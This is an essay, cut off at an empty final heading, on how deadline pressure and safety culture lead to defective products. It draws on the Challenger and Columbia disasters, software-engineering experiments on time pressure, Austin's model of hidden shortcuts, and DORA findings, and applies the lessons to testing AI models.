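# Company culture and deadline pressure as causes of defective AI products: evidence from software and safety engineering

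## How pressure and culture could cause defects, and what would show it

Companies sometimes release software or machines that their own engineers had reason to think were not ready. When such a product hurts someone, people usually explain it by saying that the company was in a hurry or that its staff had got used to safety giving way to other goals. Sociologists and safety engineers have studied both explanations for decades, mostly through accidents in fields such as spaceflight, nuclear power and aviation. Critics of AI companies now apply them to chatbots and driverless cars. These critics may well be right, but both explanations are easy to offer after an accident, and it is hard to show that pressure or culture caused a given fault.

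### The basic terms

A defect is a property of a system that makes it behave in a harmful or unintended way. It may come from the code, the design, a missing safeguard, or training, in which an AI model learns its behaviour from data. The definition has to be this broad because accidents can happen even when no single component has failed, as Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters.

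Production pressure is pressure from deadlines, budgets or competitors to deliver sooner than careful work allows. Workplace researchers often use the term more broadly. *The impact of emotional contagion on workplace safety* applies it to any job demands tied to profit or efficiency goals, and cites studies in which workers under such pressure were more inclined to bypass safety rules. The narrower sense is more useful for judging products, because almost every job has efficiency goals.

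Safety culture is the shared habits and beliefs that affect how much weight an organization gives safety when it conflicts with other goals. Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, so they survey employees about safety at their workplace and call the result the safety climate. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* argues against treating pressure and climate as opposite ends of one scale, because an organization can push hard on both production and safety, and its employees can sincerely rank safety first while doing whatever earns rewards. When production and safety conflict, employees look to their manager for cues, according to *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units*.

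Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, calls "safety culture" a common trope that people offer both as an explanation for accidents and as a recipe for improvement. The explanation is circular if the accident itself is the only evidence that the safety culture was bad.

### Four mechanisms

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) draw four recurring mechanisms from research on disasters and argue that AI companies show all of them. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia provides a well-documented example of each. Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003 after insulating foam struck its wing during launch.

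Production pressure can shift the burden of proof. Ordinarily, whoever wants to launch has to show that launching is safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes managers instead asking worried engineers to "prove that it was unsafe to fly". When the engineers wanted photographs of the damage to the shuttle, managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures without explaining how, although only the pictures could have supplied the proof. The same shift would occur in software if a tester suspected that an update leaked customer data and her manager planned to ship it on Friday unless she could reproduce the leak by Thursday. The shift matters most when evidence is thin, because a product that nobody has tested then ships instead of waiting for tests.

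Past success can also give false assurance. NASA flew 87 missions without a major accident between the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the loss of Columbia. Even if all 87 flights had been alike, that record would rule out only a risk of loss above about 3.4% per flight at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.966^87 is roughly 0.05. The record was therefore compatible with a one-in-thirty chance of losing the crew on each flight. A software team reasons the same way when it has skipped the full security review on six releases, seen nothing go wrong, and skips it on the seventh.

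Structural secrecy occurs when division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from decision-makers, without anyone meaning to hide it. The engineers who assessed the foam strike presented their analysis as incomplete and uncertain. A manager thought it was rigorous and gave the team running the mission a short spoken summary. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the uncertainties were lost in this process. In a software company, a tester might report that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one in fifty long conversations, for unknown reasons. After the report has been summarised twice, a vice-president might read only "minor issues in long conversations".

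The remaining mechanism is the loss of independent oversight. In 1990, Congress's auditors found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw, and the Board found the same arrangement thirteen years later. The software equivalent is a reviewer who can block a release but reports to a manager whose bonus depends on the release date. Such a reviewer also tends to suffer from structural secrecy, because she mostly hears what the team under review passes on.

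### Drift or calculation

Together, these mechanisms can produce what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to see a breach of a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has come of it yet. Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she developed the idea while researching the Challenger disaster, after finding that supposed rule violations had in fact followed NASA's rules.

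The foam strikes on the shuttle show how an organisation can come to accept a defect without anyone having to decide that safety is unimportant. The design specifications did not allow for foam debris. After the first incident, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the vehicle could tolerate it, and kept flying. That decision set a precedent. Later strikes then counted as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as predicted, and the range of acceptable damage grew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared that range to an "elastic waistband". The largest strike up to that point came in October 2002. Managers gave it a lower status than comparable earlier strikes, set a deadline for a fix, and then moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight.

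This history is persuasive, but it is not independent support for the theory, because Vaughan largely wrote that chapter of the Columbia report herself, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes.

In the rival account, managers cut corners knowingly. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes this account using earlier scholars' term, the "amoral calculator". Suppose a company gains G by cutting a corner and faces a penalty F with probability p. The amoral calculator cuts the corner whenever G is larger than p × F, and counts harm to other people only if it costs the company.

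Some managers do weigh other people's deaths against costs. In the case of the Ford Pinto, which had a dangerous design, company documents compared the cost of a redesign with a quantified loss of life. But Vaughan finds the wider evidence thin. The researcher Grabosky examined seventeen cases of misconduct by public bodies and found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. That ratio can't be applied directly to companies, because they have profits to protect and a manager who does put a price on deaths has good reason not to write it down.

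The two accounts imply different written evidence and different remedies. Any record of a calculated decision would show someone recognizing a harm and accepting it for money, while normalization leaves a series of orderly approvals, each relying on the one before. Heavier fines should deter people who weigh harm against money, but they do much less to deter people who believe they are following the rules. Vaughan also argues that if a company merely replaces the person responsible, the successor will face the same conditions. Production pressure matters in both accounts, but in hers it acts earlier, by shaping which options look reasonable before anyone starts weighing them.

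Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most vigorously to the Challenger launch, disliked this explanation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told Vaughan. He had a point, because a theory of shared blindness doesn't easily explain the people who did see the danger. Both accounts can also be true of the same company. An executive may choose a release date knowing the risks, while engineers two levels down gradually lower their standards to meet it without noticing.

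### Are such accidents preventable?

Researchers also disagree about how much any organization can do to prevent accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds complexity. According to *Errors in organizations* (2016), Perrow later advised spreading out the risk and limiting the possible damage, for instance by keeping tanker cars of chlorine out of dense cities.

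Researchers on high-reliability organizations are more hopeful. They hold that good design and management can compensate for human error and prevent most catastrophes. They favour examples such as the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which by 2003 had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the arithmetic used above for the shuttle, that record rules out a risk higher than about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year, so it is much stronger evidence of safety than the shuttle's 87 successful flights. The programme's leaders ask for minority opinions, and when nobody dissents, management has to do the critical examination itself.

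The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought neither theory entirely fitted its case and drew on both. It took its picture of a good safety culture from the high-reliability researchers and its warning that more layers of protection are not always better from Perrow. The choice of theory matters when assigning blame, because an accident is weak evidence of a bad culture if Perrow is right about the system, but suggests that somebody let good practice lapse if the high-reliability researchers are right.

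Kroll and colleagues accept that failure is a normal behaviour of complex systems, but add that in the famous disasters people knew the hazards beforehand and did not act. That would be evidence against the view that such disasters are simply inevitable. But the claim depends on judging who knew what, and such judgements are unreliable once the outcome is known.

### Why causation is hard to show

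Hindsight affects even careful investigators. Fifteen working engineers took part in the discussion on the eve of the Challenger launch. Vaughan found that the official commission called the seven who had opposed launching to testify and none of those in favour, which made the decision look simpler than it had been. One commissioner, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the shuttle flights to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that people playing Russian roulette know they may be about to die, and NASA's staff had not seen their decisions that way. A warning memo that looks damning after an accident may have been one of hundreds received at the time.

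Another problem is that investigators often study only failures. Suppose they find a rushed schedule behind nine out of ten defective releases. This is evidence that rushing causes defects only if rushed schedules are less common among releases that turned out fine. Barkett and colleagues chose their disasters for the quality of the records, and concede that "consistency is not proof". They also cite, as support, a review of thirty-three studies that found normalization in every high-risk industry it covered. But a process found everywhere cannot by itself explain why one organization had a disaster and its neighbour did not. Vaughan's later book on air traffic control helps here because it examines a system that mostly gets things right. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2023) presents it as a "negative case".

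Nearly every project has a deadline, so the most useful comparisons hold the pressure fixed and vary something else. In the shuttle programme, for example, NASA stopped launching, sometimes for months, when it found wiring malfunctions, or cracks in a part whose failure could clearly destroy the vehicle, even though it was under schedule pressure then too. So schedule pressure alone did not determine how NASA handled a safety problem. The pressure was harmful when engineers had already classified the problem as routine.

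Comparisons between organizations are weaker evidence. The Air Force has an independent corporation verify its rockets before launch, and the Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for those launches, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. Independent checking may explain the gap, but differences in rockets, budgets or payloads could also account for some of it. Random assignment would settle the matter, but researchers can randomly assign deadlines only for small tasks, not for rockets or major AI models.

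### Questions for each case, and how far to trust the answers

Short of an experiment, five questions help to separate a causal story from a merely plausible one:

- What exactly was the defect? Without a definite fault there is nothing for pressure to have caused.
- What pressure existed, and was it greater than usual? A rival's launch date or a budget cut says more than a general atmosphere of hurry.
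- Who knew about the problem beforehand, and how confident were they?
- What document links the pressure to the defect? An email cancelling a test in order to keep a date would be close to ideal.
- What else could explain it? Candidates include an honest mistake, a deliberate product choice, and a technical problem that another six months would not have solved.

The answers come from sources of very different quality. From strongest to weakest, the usual order is:

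1. Official investigations, whose members can often compel documents and testimony. They still make mistakes. The Challenger commission had three months to finish, and Vaughan traces several of its errors to that deadline.
2. A company's own admissions, including any post-mortem, meaning its written account of what went wrong and why. These are most credible where they embarrass the company, and less so on the question of motive.
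3. Newspaper reports, which gain a lot from documents or from several sources who agree. Readers usually cannot check anonymous sources for themselves.
4. The accounts of former employees. They were there, but structural secrecy applies to them too, and each saw only part of the organization.
5. Allegations in lawsuits, which one side's lawyers write in order to win and which no court has yet tested.

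The order is only a default. An internal email written before the release and filed in a lawsuit can be better evidence than a polished post-mortem published afterwards.

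## What experiments and field studies say about deadlines and software quality

Researchers have set deadlines for small programming and testing tasks and compared hurried software projects with unhurried ones. In most of these studies, people under time pressure worked faster but produced worse software. Quality seems to suffer mainly because people skip work such as reviews and tests. However, many of the studies are small, and a few of the best-known results look weaker on close reading.

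### The overall record

Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, screened 5,414 sources and kept 102. Some define time pressure as a person's sense that time is scarce for the task at hand, and others as the percentage cut from a project's normal schedule. Both definitions cover more than production pressure, because a tight schedule can still leave room for careful work.

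To judge the effects of time pressure, Kuutila and colleagues counted only studies that measured results and tested them statistically, excluding opinion surveys. Nine studies found lower quality under time pressure and three found higher quality. Seven found that time pressure improved efficiency, meaning less calendar time, less labour or more defects found per hour. Two found that it improved efficiency only up to a point, and two found that it reduced efficiency.

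The tally on quality is a rough guide, because it counts weak and strong results equally and doesn't measure the size of the effect. Two of the three contrary results are so weak that they amount to finding nothing, and the third is a raw correlation that ignores other differences between the projects. Some of the nine are weak too. One reports a link between schedule pressure and defects that chance alone would produce about 40% of the time. Kuutila and colleagues included such results on purpose, reasoning fairly that many weak results pointing the same way are evidence when taken together.

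Some studies estimate how much defects vary with deadline pressure. Cataldo studied software projects spread over several sites and found that the expected number of defects was 47% higher at the highest level of pressure in the data than at the lowest. In a system of 1.5 million lines of code, Cataldo and Herbsleb found that a feature was 0.8% less likely to fail at integration for each extra week spent on it. But Hale and colleagues compared expedited projects with ordinary ones at a single company and found no clear difference in defects.

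The type of work may matter more than these averages suggest. Investigators at a telecom company attributed 40% of all defects to time pressure, including 70% of faulty algorithms but only 17% of missing or wrong functions. These attributions are somewhat doubtful because investigators already know about the deadline when they look for a bug's cause. But hindsight alone doesn't explain the large difference between the two types of defect.

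### Where the pressure comes from

Bad estimates are the usual cause of deadline pressure, according to Kuutila and colleagues. In *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen (2014) puts the average overrun at around 30% and reports that estimates have become little more accurate since the 1980s. At that rate, a job planned at ten person-months takes about thirteen. If neither the date nor the staffing changes, the team has to do the extra three person-months of work in overtime or skip it, even though nobody told them to rush.

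Pressure from clients and managers also contributes to these errors. An article on InfoQ, a site for software developers, explains that people who know a client's budget or hoped-for date unconsciously shift their estimates towards it. Clients who focus on a low price make this worse, according to AcaWiki's *What we do and don't know about software development effort estimation*. At one company in the Kuutila review, some engineers admitted that estimating had turned into guessing what managers and customers wanted to hear.

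Other studies in the review describe workplaces that sustained their own time pressure. Perlow and colleagues observed an internet start-up for 19 months as it grew from four students into a $125 million company and then went bankrupt. Its managers decided to "light a fire under the company". Quick decisions brought growth, which seemed to require even quicker ones. Eventually the managers ignored valid objections because they had come to value speed over the quality of their decisions. The study shows how urgency can reinforce itself, but one bankruptcy can't show that haste was the cause, since slower start-ups fail too.

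*What do we know about time pressure in software development?* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2020), a later summary for practitioners, lists company culture as a cause of time pressure, alongside poor estimates and project management. This makes it hard to treat deadlines and culture as rival explanations for a defect, because culture can produce the deadlines, as it did in the start-up.

### Do hurried people work worse, or just less?

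*Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) reports the most informative experiment on whether pressure makes people careless or makes them stop sooner while working as carefully as before. A company has to reduce the pressure if it makes people careless, but if they only stop sooner, the company can also protect time for the work that matters most.

Researchers gave 54 software engineering students a specification, a description of what a program should do. The students had to write test cases for it and list any defects they found in it, such as contradictions or missing rules. One session covered a cash machine and the other a web shop. Students who came to both worked under pressure in one and without it in the other, and the two sessions produced 97 observations. The pressure came from a bonus that multiplied a student's points by 1.8 if she finished in five minutes, by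 1 if she took 45 minutes and by 0.2 if she took 85.

The hurried students found 4.32 defects on average, about 9% fewer than the 4.77 the others found. The two groups' test cases were equally good. Because the hurried students finished sooner, they found over a third more defects per hour. The 9% difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss. The margin of error runs from a slight benefit from hurrying to a medium-sized loss.

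Mäntylä and colleagues think that hurried students missed defects only because they spent less time looking. Students who spent longer found more defects, and those who felt more rushed did not find fewer. This is good evidence about a short, well-defined task with almost nothing at stake, since the points came to 3.6% of the course total. Nobody checked whether the defects hurried students missed were the serious ones.

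Mäntylä and Itkonen found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on testing software by hand. Each hurried tester found fewer defects, but for the same total effort, a group of hurried testers could find 71% more than unhurried testers. Someone then has to remove duplicate reports. The gain makes sense if a tester finds the obvious problems early and different testers notice different things.

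Hurrying people doesn't help with every task. When Topi and colleagues had people write database queries under time pressure, the participants worked no faster and wrote fewer correct queries. Mäntylä and colleagues suggest that time pressure suits tasks that reward quantity, such as finding as many bugs as possible, but not complex tasks that need one correct answer, such as programming an encryption algorithm. If so, hurrying testers may do less harm than hurrying designers, provided the testers still have enough total time. They often don't, because testing comes last and earlier delays reduce the time left for it.

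An estimate can create pressure even when it is wrong. In *Impact of Effort Estimates on Software Project Work*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2001) gave programmers an estimate that was too low. The estimate was 40% below what their earlier work justified, according to *Time Pressure Improves Productivity & Quality…Up to a Point*, an article by the consultancy Mountain Goat Software. The programmers spent less effort and made more errors, although they gained nothing by finishing early. Only ten people took part, too few to show how large the effect is, but the result fits the field studies, in which wrong estimates are common.

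### Moderate and heavy pressure

The research is less clear-cut than the common belief among managers that a little pressure helps and a lot does harm. That idea comes from the Yerkes–Dodson law, a century-old finding in psychology that performance improves with arousal up to a point and then declines. Mountain Goat Software quantifies the idea, citing Nan and Harter for the claim that cutting a team's estimate by up to 20% speeds up delivery.

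Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, analysed data from one technology company from 1984 to 1994. They measured pressure as the share that management cut from the team's own estimate, so shortening ten months to eight counts as 20%. Projects under very low or very high pressure were slower. Projects were fastest at a cut of 55% and cheapest at 74%. Taken literally, these figures imply that a project estimated at twelve months should get a deadline less than six months away. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, and figures this extreme could also mean that teams had padded their estimates.

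A later study, *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time* (Nan and Harter, 2009), did not replicate the curve for deadlines. Across 66 projects at a firm with $25 billion in annual revenue, moderate budget pressure was associated with the quickest and cheapest projects, but schedule pressure showed no significant curve. Nan and Harter had predicted one, and suspected that clients' involvement in the work had eroded the benefits of a tight schedule.

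The popular rule has little evidence behind it. Both of the "up to a point" results in the Kuutila tally come from this one team, and both concern time and effort, not defects. The 2003 paper tested for an effect on quality and found none, but it measured quality by how few defects turned up in final testing, so a team that rushed its tests would score better.

The claim that heavy pressure does harm has more support. Rahmandad and Weiss interviewed developers and concluded that people under pressure work harder but also start to drop requirements, code reviews, tests and documentation. In Verner and colleagues' survey of software failures, aggressive delivery dates led teams to skip quality checks in six of eight projects. Because those projects had failed, the survey cannot show how often teams skip checks and still succeed.

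Management also affects how much harm a given amount of pressure does. Maruping and colleagues surveyed software teams and found the familiar pattern of teamwork improving under some pressure and deteriorating under more. The deterioration disappeared in teams whose managers were good at pacing the work, for example by setting interim milestones and reordering priorities. This survey result may partly reflect that well-run teams feel better about everything. But if it holds, the safe level of pressure differs from team to team.

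### Austin's model of shortcuts

In most of these experiments the researchers checked the work afterwards, but developers at a company can often take shortcuts that sacrifice quality to save time without their managers noticing. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes developers who were running late with the software for a new manufacturing plant. They chose a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, when their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

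Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, built a mathematical model of that choice. Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, set it out as follows:

1. Two developers report to the same manager. Each deadline has a probability p of being unrealistic, and neither developer knows whether the other's deadline is realistic.
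2. A developer with a realistic deadline does good work on time. With an unrealistic one, she must either report a delay or take a shortcut, which the manager cannot detect.
3. If she reports a delay while her colleague appears to be on time, she looks bad and suffers a career penalty C. If both report delays, neither looks bad.
4. Poor quality hurts both developers, because it damages the company's image. The penalty to each is Q1 if one of them takes a shortcut and Q2 if both do. C is larger than Q2, and Q2 is larger than Q1.

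Suppose a developer has an unrealistic deadline and trusts her colleague to be honest. Reporting the delay hurts her only if the colleague's deadline was realistic, which has probability 1 − p. Her expected loss from honesty is therefore (1 − p) × C, while her loss from a shortcut is Q1. She takes the shortcut if the first loss is larger, which happens when p is below 1 − Q1/C.

As an example with invented numbers, let C be 10 and Q1 be 3, so the threshold is 0.7. At first, 80% of deadlines are unrealistic. The developer loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 by reporting a delay, which is less than 3, so she reports her delays. Her manager sees the late work and adds slack until only half of the deadlines are unrealistic. She would now lose 0.5 × 10 = 5 by reporting a delay, so she takes a shortcut whenever a deadline is unrealistic. The extra slack has raised the share of tasks with shortcuts from none to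 half. If the manager added slack until only 20% of deadlines were unrealistic, that share would drop to 20%, but each late developer would be even more tempted to take a shortcut, because lateness would be rarer and more embarrassing.

This is why slack does not always protect quality in the model. Austin advises managers to plan with generous, accurate estimates but to give developers aggressive targets that few people regularly meet, so that missing one carries little stigma.

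The argument is clever, but tight deadlines alone are not enough to make it work. Suppose that Q2 is 5 in the example, that 80% of deadlines are unrealistic, and that the developer expects her colleague to take shortcuts. If she is honest, she will be the only one who looks late. Her total loss will be 12.4, with 10 from the harm to her career and an average of 2.4 from her colleague's poor work. Her loss from taking a shortcut is only 4.6, so she takes it. A team in which everyone takes shortcuts has no reason to stop, however common unrealistic deadlines become.

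The manager also has to forgive lateness once it becomes common. If a company punishes every missed date, perhaps because a rival is about to launch, honesty always brings the penalty C and the threshold disappears. Few executives who announce a launch date are likely to mean it as a target most people will miss.

Derek Jones, who writes the blog *The Shape of Code*, finds the analysis interesting but useless in practice, because nobody has reasonable estimates of p or the penalties. He suggests regular code reviews, which make someone more likely to catch a lone shortcut. Reviews seem the better remedy, because they make it less safe to assume that shortcuts will stay hidden and don't require anyone to calibrate unrealistic deadlines.

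### Testing the model on students

Basten and colleagues ran the first experiments on Austin's model, almost twenty years after he published it. In one, 48 students chose between abstract options for money over 48 rounds. In the other, 124 students did small web-page programming tasks over 11 rounds. The penalties put the threshold at p = 0.5, so if the model were exactly right, students would take every possible shortcut below that point and none above it. The last column of this table shows shortcuts as a share of all tasks, including those with realistic deadlines.

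| Experiment | Unrealistic deadlines (p) | Shortcuts, as a share of unrealistic deadlines | Shortcuts, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract choices | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Programming tasks | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| | 90% | 40% | 36% |

Basten and colleagues conclude that quality is generally higher when more deadlines are unrealistic. Students became more honest about each unrealistic deadline, which supports Austin's point about stigma. But they also faced many more of them, and a customer cares about the total number of shortcuts in the product. In the programming experiment, that total was highest, at 36% of tasks, when nearly every deadline was unrealistic. In the abstract choices, it fell clearly only when 90% of deadlines were unrealistic, a level that Basten and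 colleagues think might be unworkable. The results support removing the stigma of lateness but do little to justify setting impossible deadlines.

### Fast teams with stable software

The strongest evidence against a simple trade-off between speed and quality comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now owned by Google. DORA surveys software professionals about how often their teams release changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often a release causes a failure that needs urgent repair, and how quickly the team recovers. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that teams that release quickly also tend to have fewer failures and shorter recoveries.

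The 2024 survey shows the same tendency at the extremes. The fastest group could release on demand, often several times a day, and reported that about 5% of releases failed. The slowest group released at most once a month and reported about 40%. The two groups in between reversed the pattern, with the faster one reporting 20% and the slower one 10%. Respondents rated their own teams, and skilled teams may both release faster and have fewer failures because they are better at everything.

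Part of the pattern is arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one change in every hundred is faulty. A team that releases each change separately has a failure rate of 1%. A team that releases 200 changes at a time will see about 87% of its releases fail (1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87), even though its programmers are just as careful. The team with small releases does have a real advantage, because it knows which change caused a failure and can withdraw it within minutes.

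DORA's findings are compatible with the experiments on time pressure because releasing often is different from having to finish by a certain date. A team that releases every day can easily hold back a doubtful change until the next day. If automatic tests run on every change, a developer also can't quietly skip them. A team with a fixed date and feature list has neither protection, and if its budget is fixed too, it can only cut quality.

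Frequent releases do not remove the pressure by themselves, because short cycles can bring a new deadline every few weeks. Mäntylä and colleagues note that when the makers of the Firefox browser moved to rapid releases, they had to hire more testers and reduce the range of tests that check whether old features still work. One large software company in the Kuutila review avoided this pressure by following several weeks of regular work with a period of unallocated time, in which developers stopped coding and dealt with whatever had come up. Teams with these buffers kept to their schedules better. Everyone could see the slack, and nobody had to admit to being late to use it.

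### Code written by AI

AI coding tools speed up writing code, but not necessarily checking it. DORA's 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery speed and a 7.2% fall in stability. The report attributed this to larger releases, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code at once. The 2025 report surveyed nearly 5,000 people, about 90% of whom used AI at work. It found that more AI use was now associated with faster delivery, but still with less stable software.

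A December 2025 comparison by the company CodeRabbit had a similar result. Among 470 proposed changes to open-source projects, CodeRabbit counted about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI as in those written by people alone. The company sells automated code review, so it has an interest in that finding. All of these figures describe the tools of 2024 and 2025, which were much weaker than today's, so they may already be out of date.

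The older research suggests one reason the stability problem could persist as the tools improve. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle. If programmers produce three times as much code and the number of reviewers stays the same, the reviewers are under more pressure even if deadlines don't change. AI can also ease that pressure by writing tests and reviewing code. The stability of AI-written code probably depends on how much of the time saved writing it is spent checking it.

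### What carries over to trained models

The experiments above all concern conventional software, where a developer can often find a defect by reading the code before anyone runs it. A trained AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Researchers can interpret some of what happens inside a model, but they cannot yet inspect it and list its defects. Testers mostly have to run the model and watch what it does, so a company that cuts testing time loses most of its chance to find problems before release.

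In another invented example, a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 500. Testers who try 300 conversations a week have a 45% chance of seeing the problem in the first week and a 95% chance within five weeks. A company that cuts testing from five weeks to one will probably miss it, however careful the testers are. It could make up for the lost weeks by hiring five times as many testers, much as a group of hurried testers did well in Mäntylä and Itkonen's experiment. But extra testers don't help with a fault that appears only after the same person has used the chatbot for a month.

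The advice to make small releases applies only partly to AI models. A company can offer a new model to 1% of users and withdraw it if something goes wrong. But retraining can change a model's behaviour in many areas at once, so a new model is more like the big release with 200 changes. When problems appear, there may be no single faulty change to find and undo.

Shortcuts are also harder to catch. Jones's remedy was code review, but a reviewer can't tell from a finished model whether someone skipped a test. The reviewer can still ask for the test records if the company requires staff to keep them.

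## Two accidents of the 1980s: Challenger and Therac-25

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients. In both cases, people reported trouble early on and others explained it away. NASA was also trying to fly more missions than it had staff or spare parts for, but nobody has found a deadline that explains the Therac-25 overdoses.

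### The seals in Challenger's boosters

Two solid-fuel boosters, built in steel segments by the contractor Morton Thiokol, helped lift each shuttle. Two thin rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with putty in front to shield them from the heat. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and close it, and the secondary ring was a backup. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the seals in one joint of the right booster had failed.

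Engineers knew about the weakness before the shuttle flew. A test in 1977 showed that pressure bent the joint open, although the designers had expected pressure to close it. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause significant problems. In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, and they reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA then waived its rule requiring a backup. Several managers still believed that the backup ring would work in all but the worst cases.

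Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the rings. When it did, managers decided how much damage they could tolerate and kept flying. The table gives the main episodes from the Commission's account, with erosion in thousandths of an inch. The rings were about 280 thousandths thick.

| Launch | Joint temperature | What engineers found afterwards | What managers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 53 | Left it out of the next top-level review |
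| February 1984 | 57°F | Gas had eroded two primary rings | Accepted erosion of up to 90, because a ring with 95 missing had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | 53°F | Soot had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | Called the risk acceptable, and did not mention temperature at the top-level review |
| April 1985 | 75°F | A primary ring at the nozzle had lost 171 and never sealed, and the backup had lost 32 | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it before each flight |
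| January 1986 | 58°F | Gas had eroded a ring in a joint between segments | Had already held Challenger's readiness review |

Under the limit set in 1984, the worst erosion that engineers predicted was about 5% below the worst they had shown a ring could survive. A year later, a ring lost 171 thousandths of an inch, nearly double the prediction. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the prediction held only if the ring had sealed to begin with. His team blamed a weak leak test, in which putty could hide a faulty seal, and raised the test's air pressure.

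That was a reasoned response, but the leak test blew holes in the putty that let hot gas through. As engineers raised the test pressure at the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the Commission they had understood the connection. They accepted more damage in return for proof that each ring could seal.

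Some engineers thought this was reckless. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the crew could die. Thiokol set up a task force to redesign the seals, but in October another engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a progress report with "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the work. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although the redesign was unfinished. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, said he did so because he "was asked to do it."

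### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. The most soot had got past the rings on the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F. Thiokol's laboratory tests suggested this was because the rings sprang back more slowly when cold. When engineers moved metal plates apart to imitate the opening joint, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with them. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In flight, a ring had well under a second to seal.

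In a telephone conference with NASA staff that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. According to *NASA Cultures* (Vaughan, 2006), 34 people in three places took part. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that NASA might then have to wait until April. Another objection was technical: a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot, so cold could not be the only cause. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked far more, but he couldn't quantify the danger.

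Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol reversed its recommendation.

Lund's explanation to the Commission is the best evidence of how that happened. In earlier reviews, he said, Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly. That night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. Richard Feynman pointed out that no honest analysis could have proved that the seals would fail in the cold, because most of Challenger's seals, five in all, held. Managers later made the same impossible demand of the engineers who were worried about Columbia.

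The engineers had stronger evidence than they presented. Managers on the call compared only the flights with damaged rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Commission included the flights without damage as well, and found that heat had damaged rings on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include the four coldest was about 1 in 300. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had made this comparison in the year since the flight at 53°F. Pressure on the final night doesn't explain this failure of analysis, although a group with more than eight or ten committed engineers might have made the comparison.

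The people who made the final launch decision never heard the argument. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to take it to the shuttle programme's managers, and Mulloy thought that the matter belonged at his own level and that his team had resolved it. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F recommendation.

### What the schedule contributed

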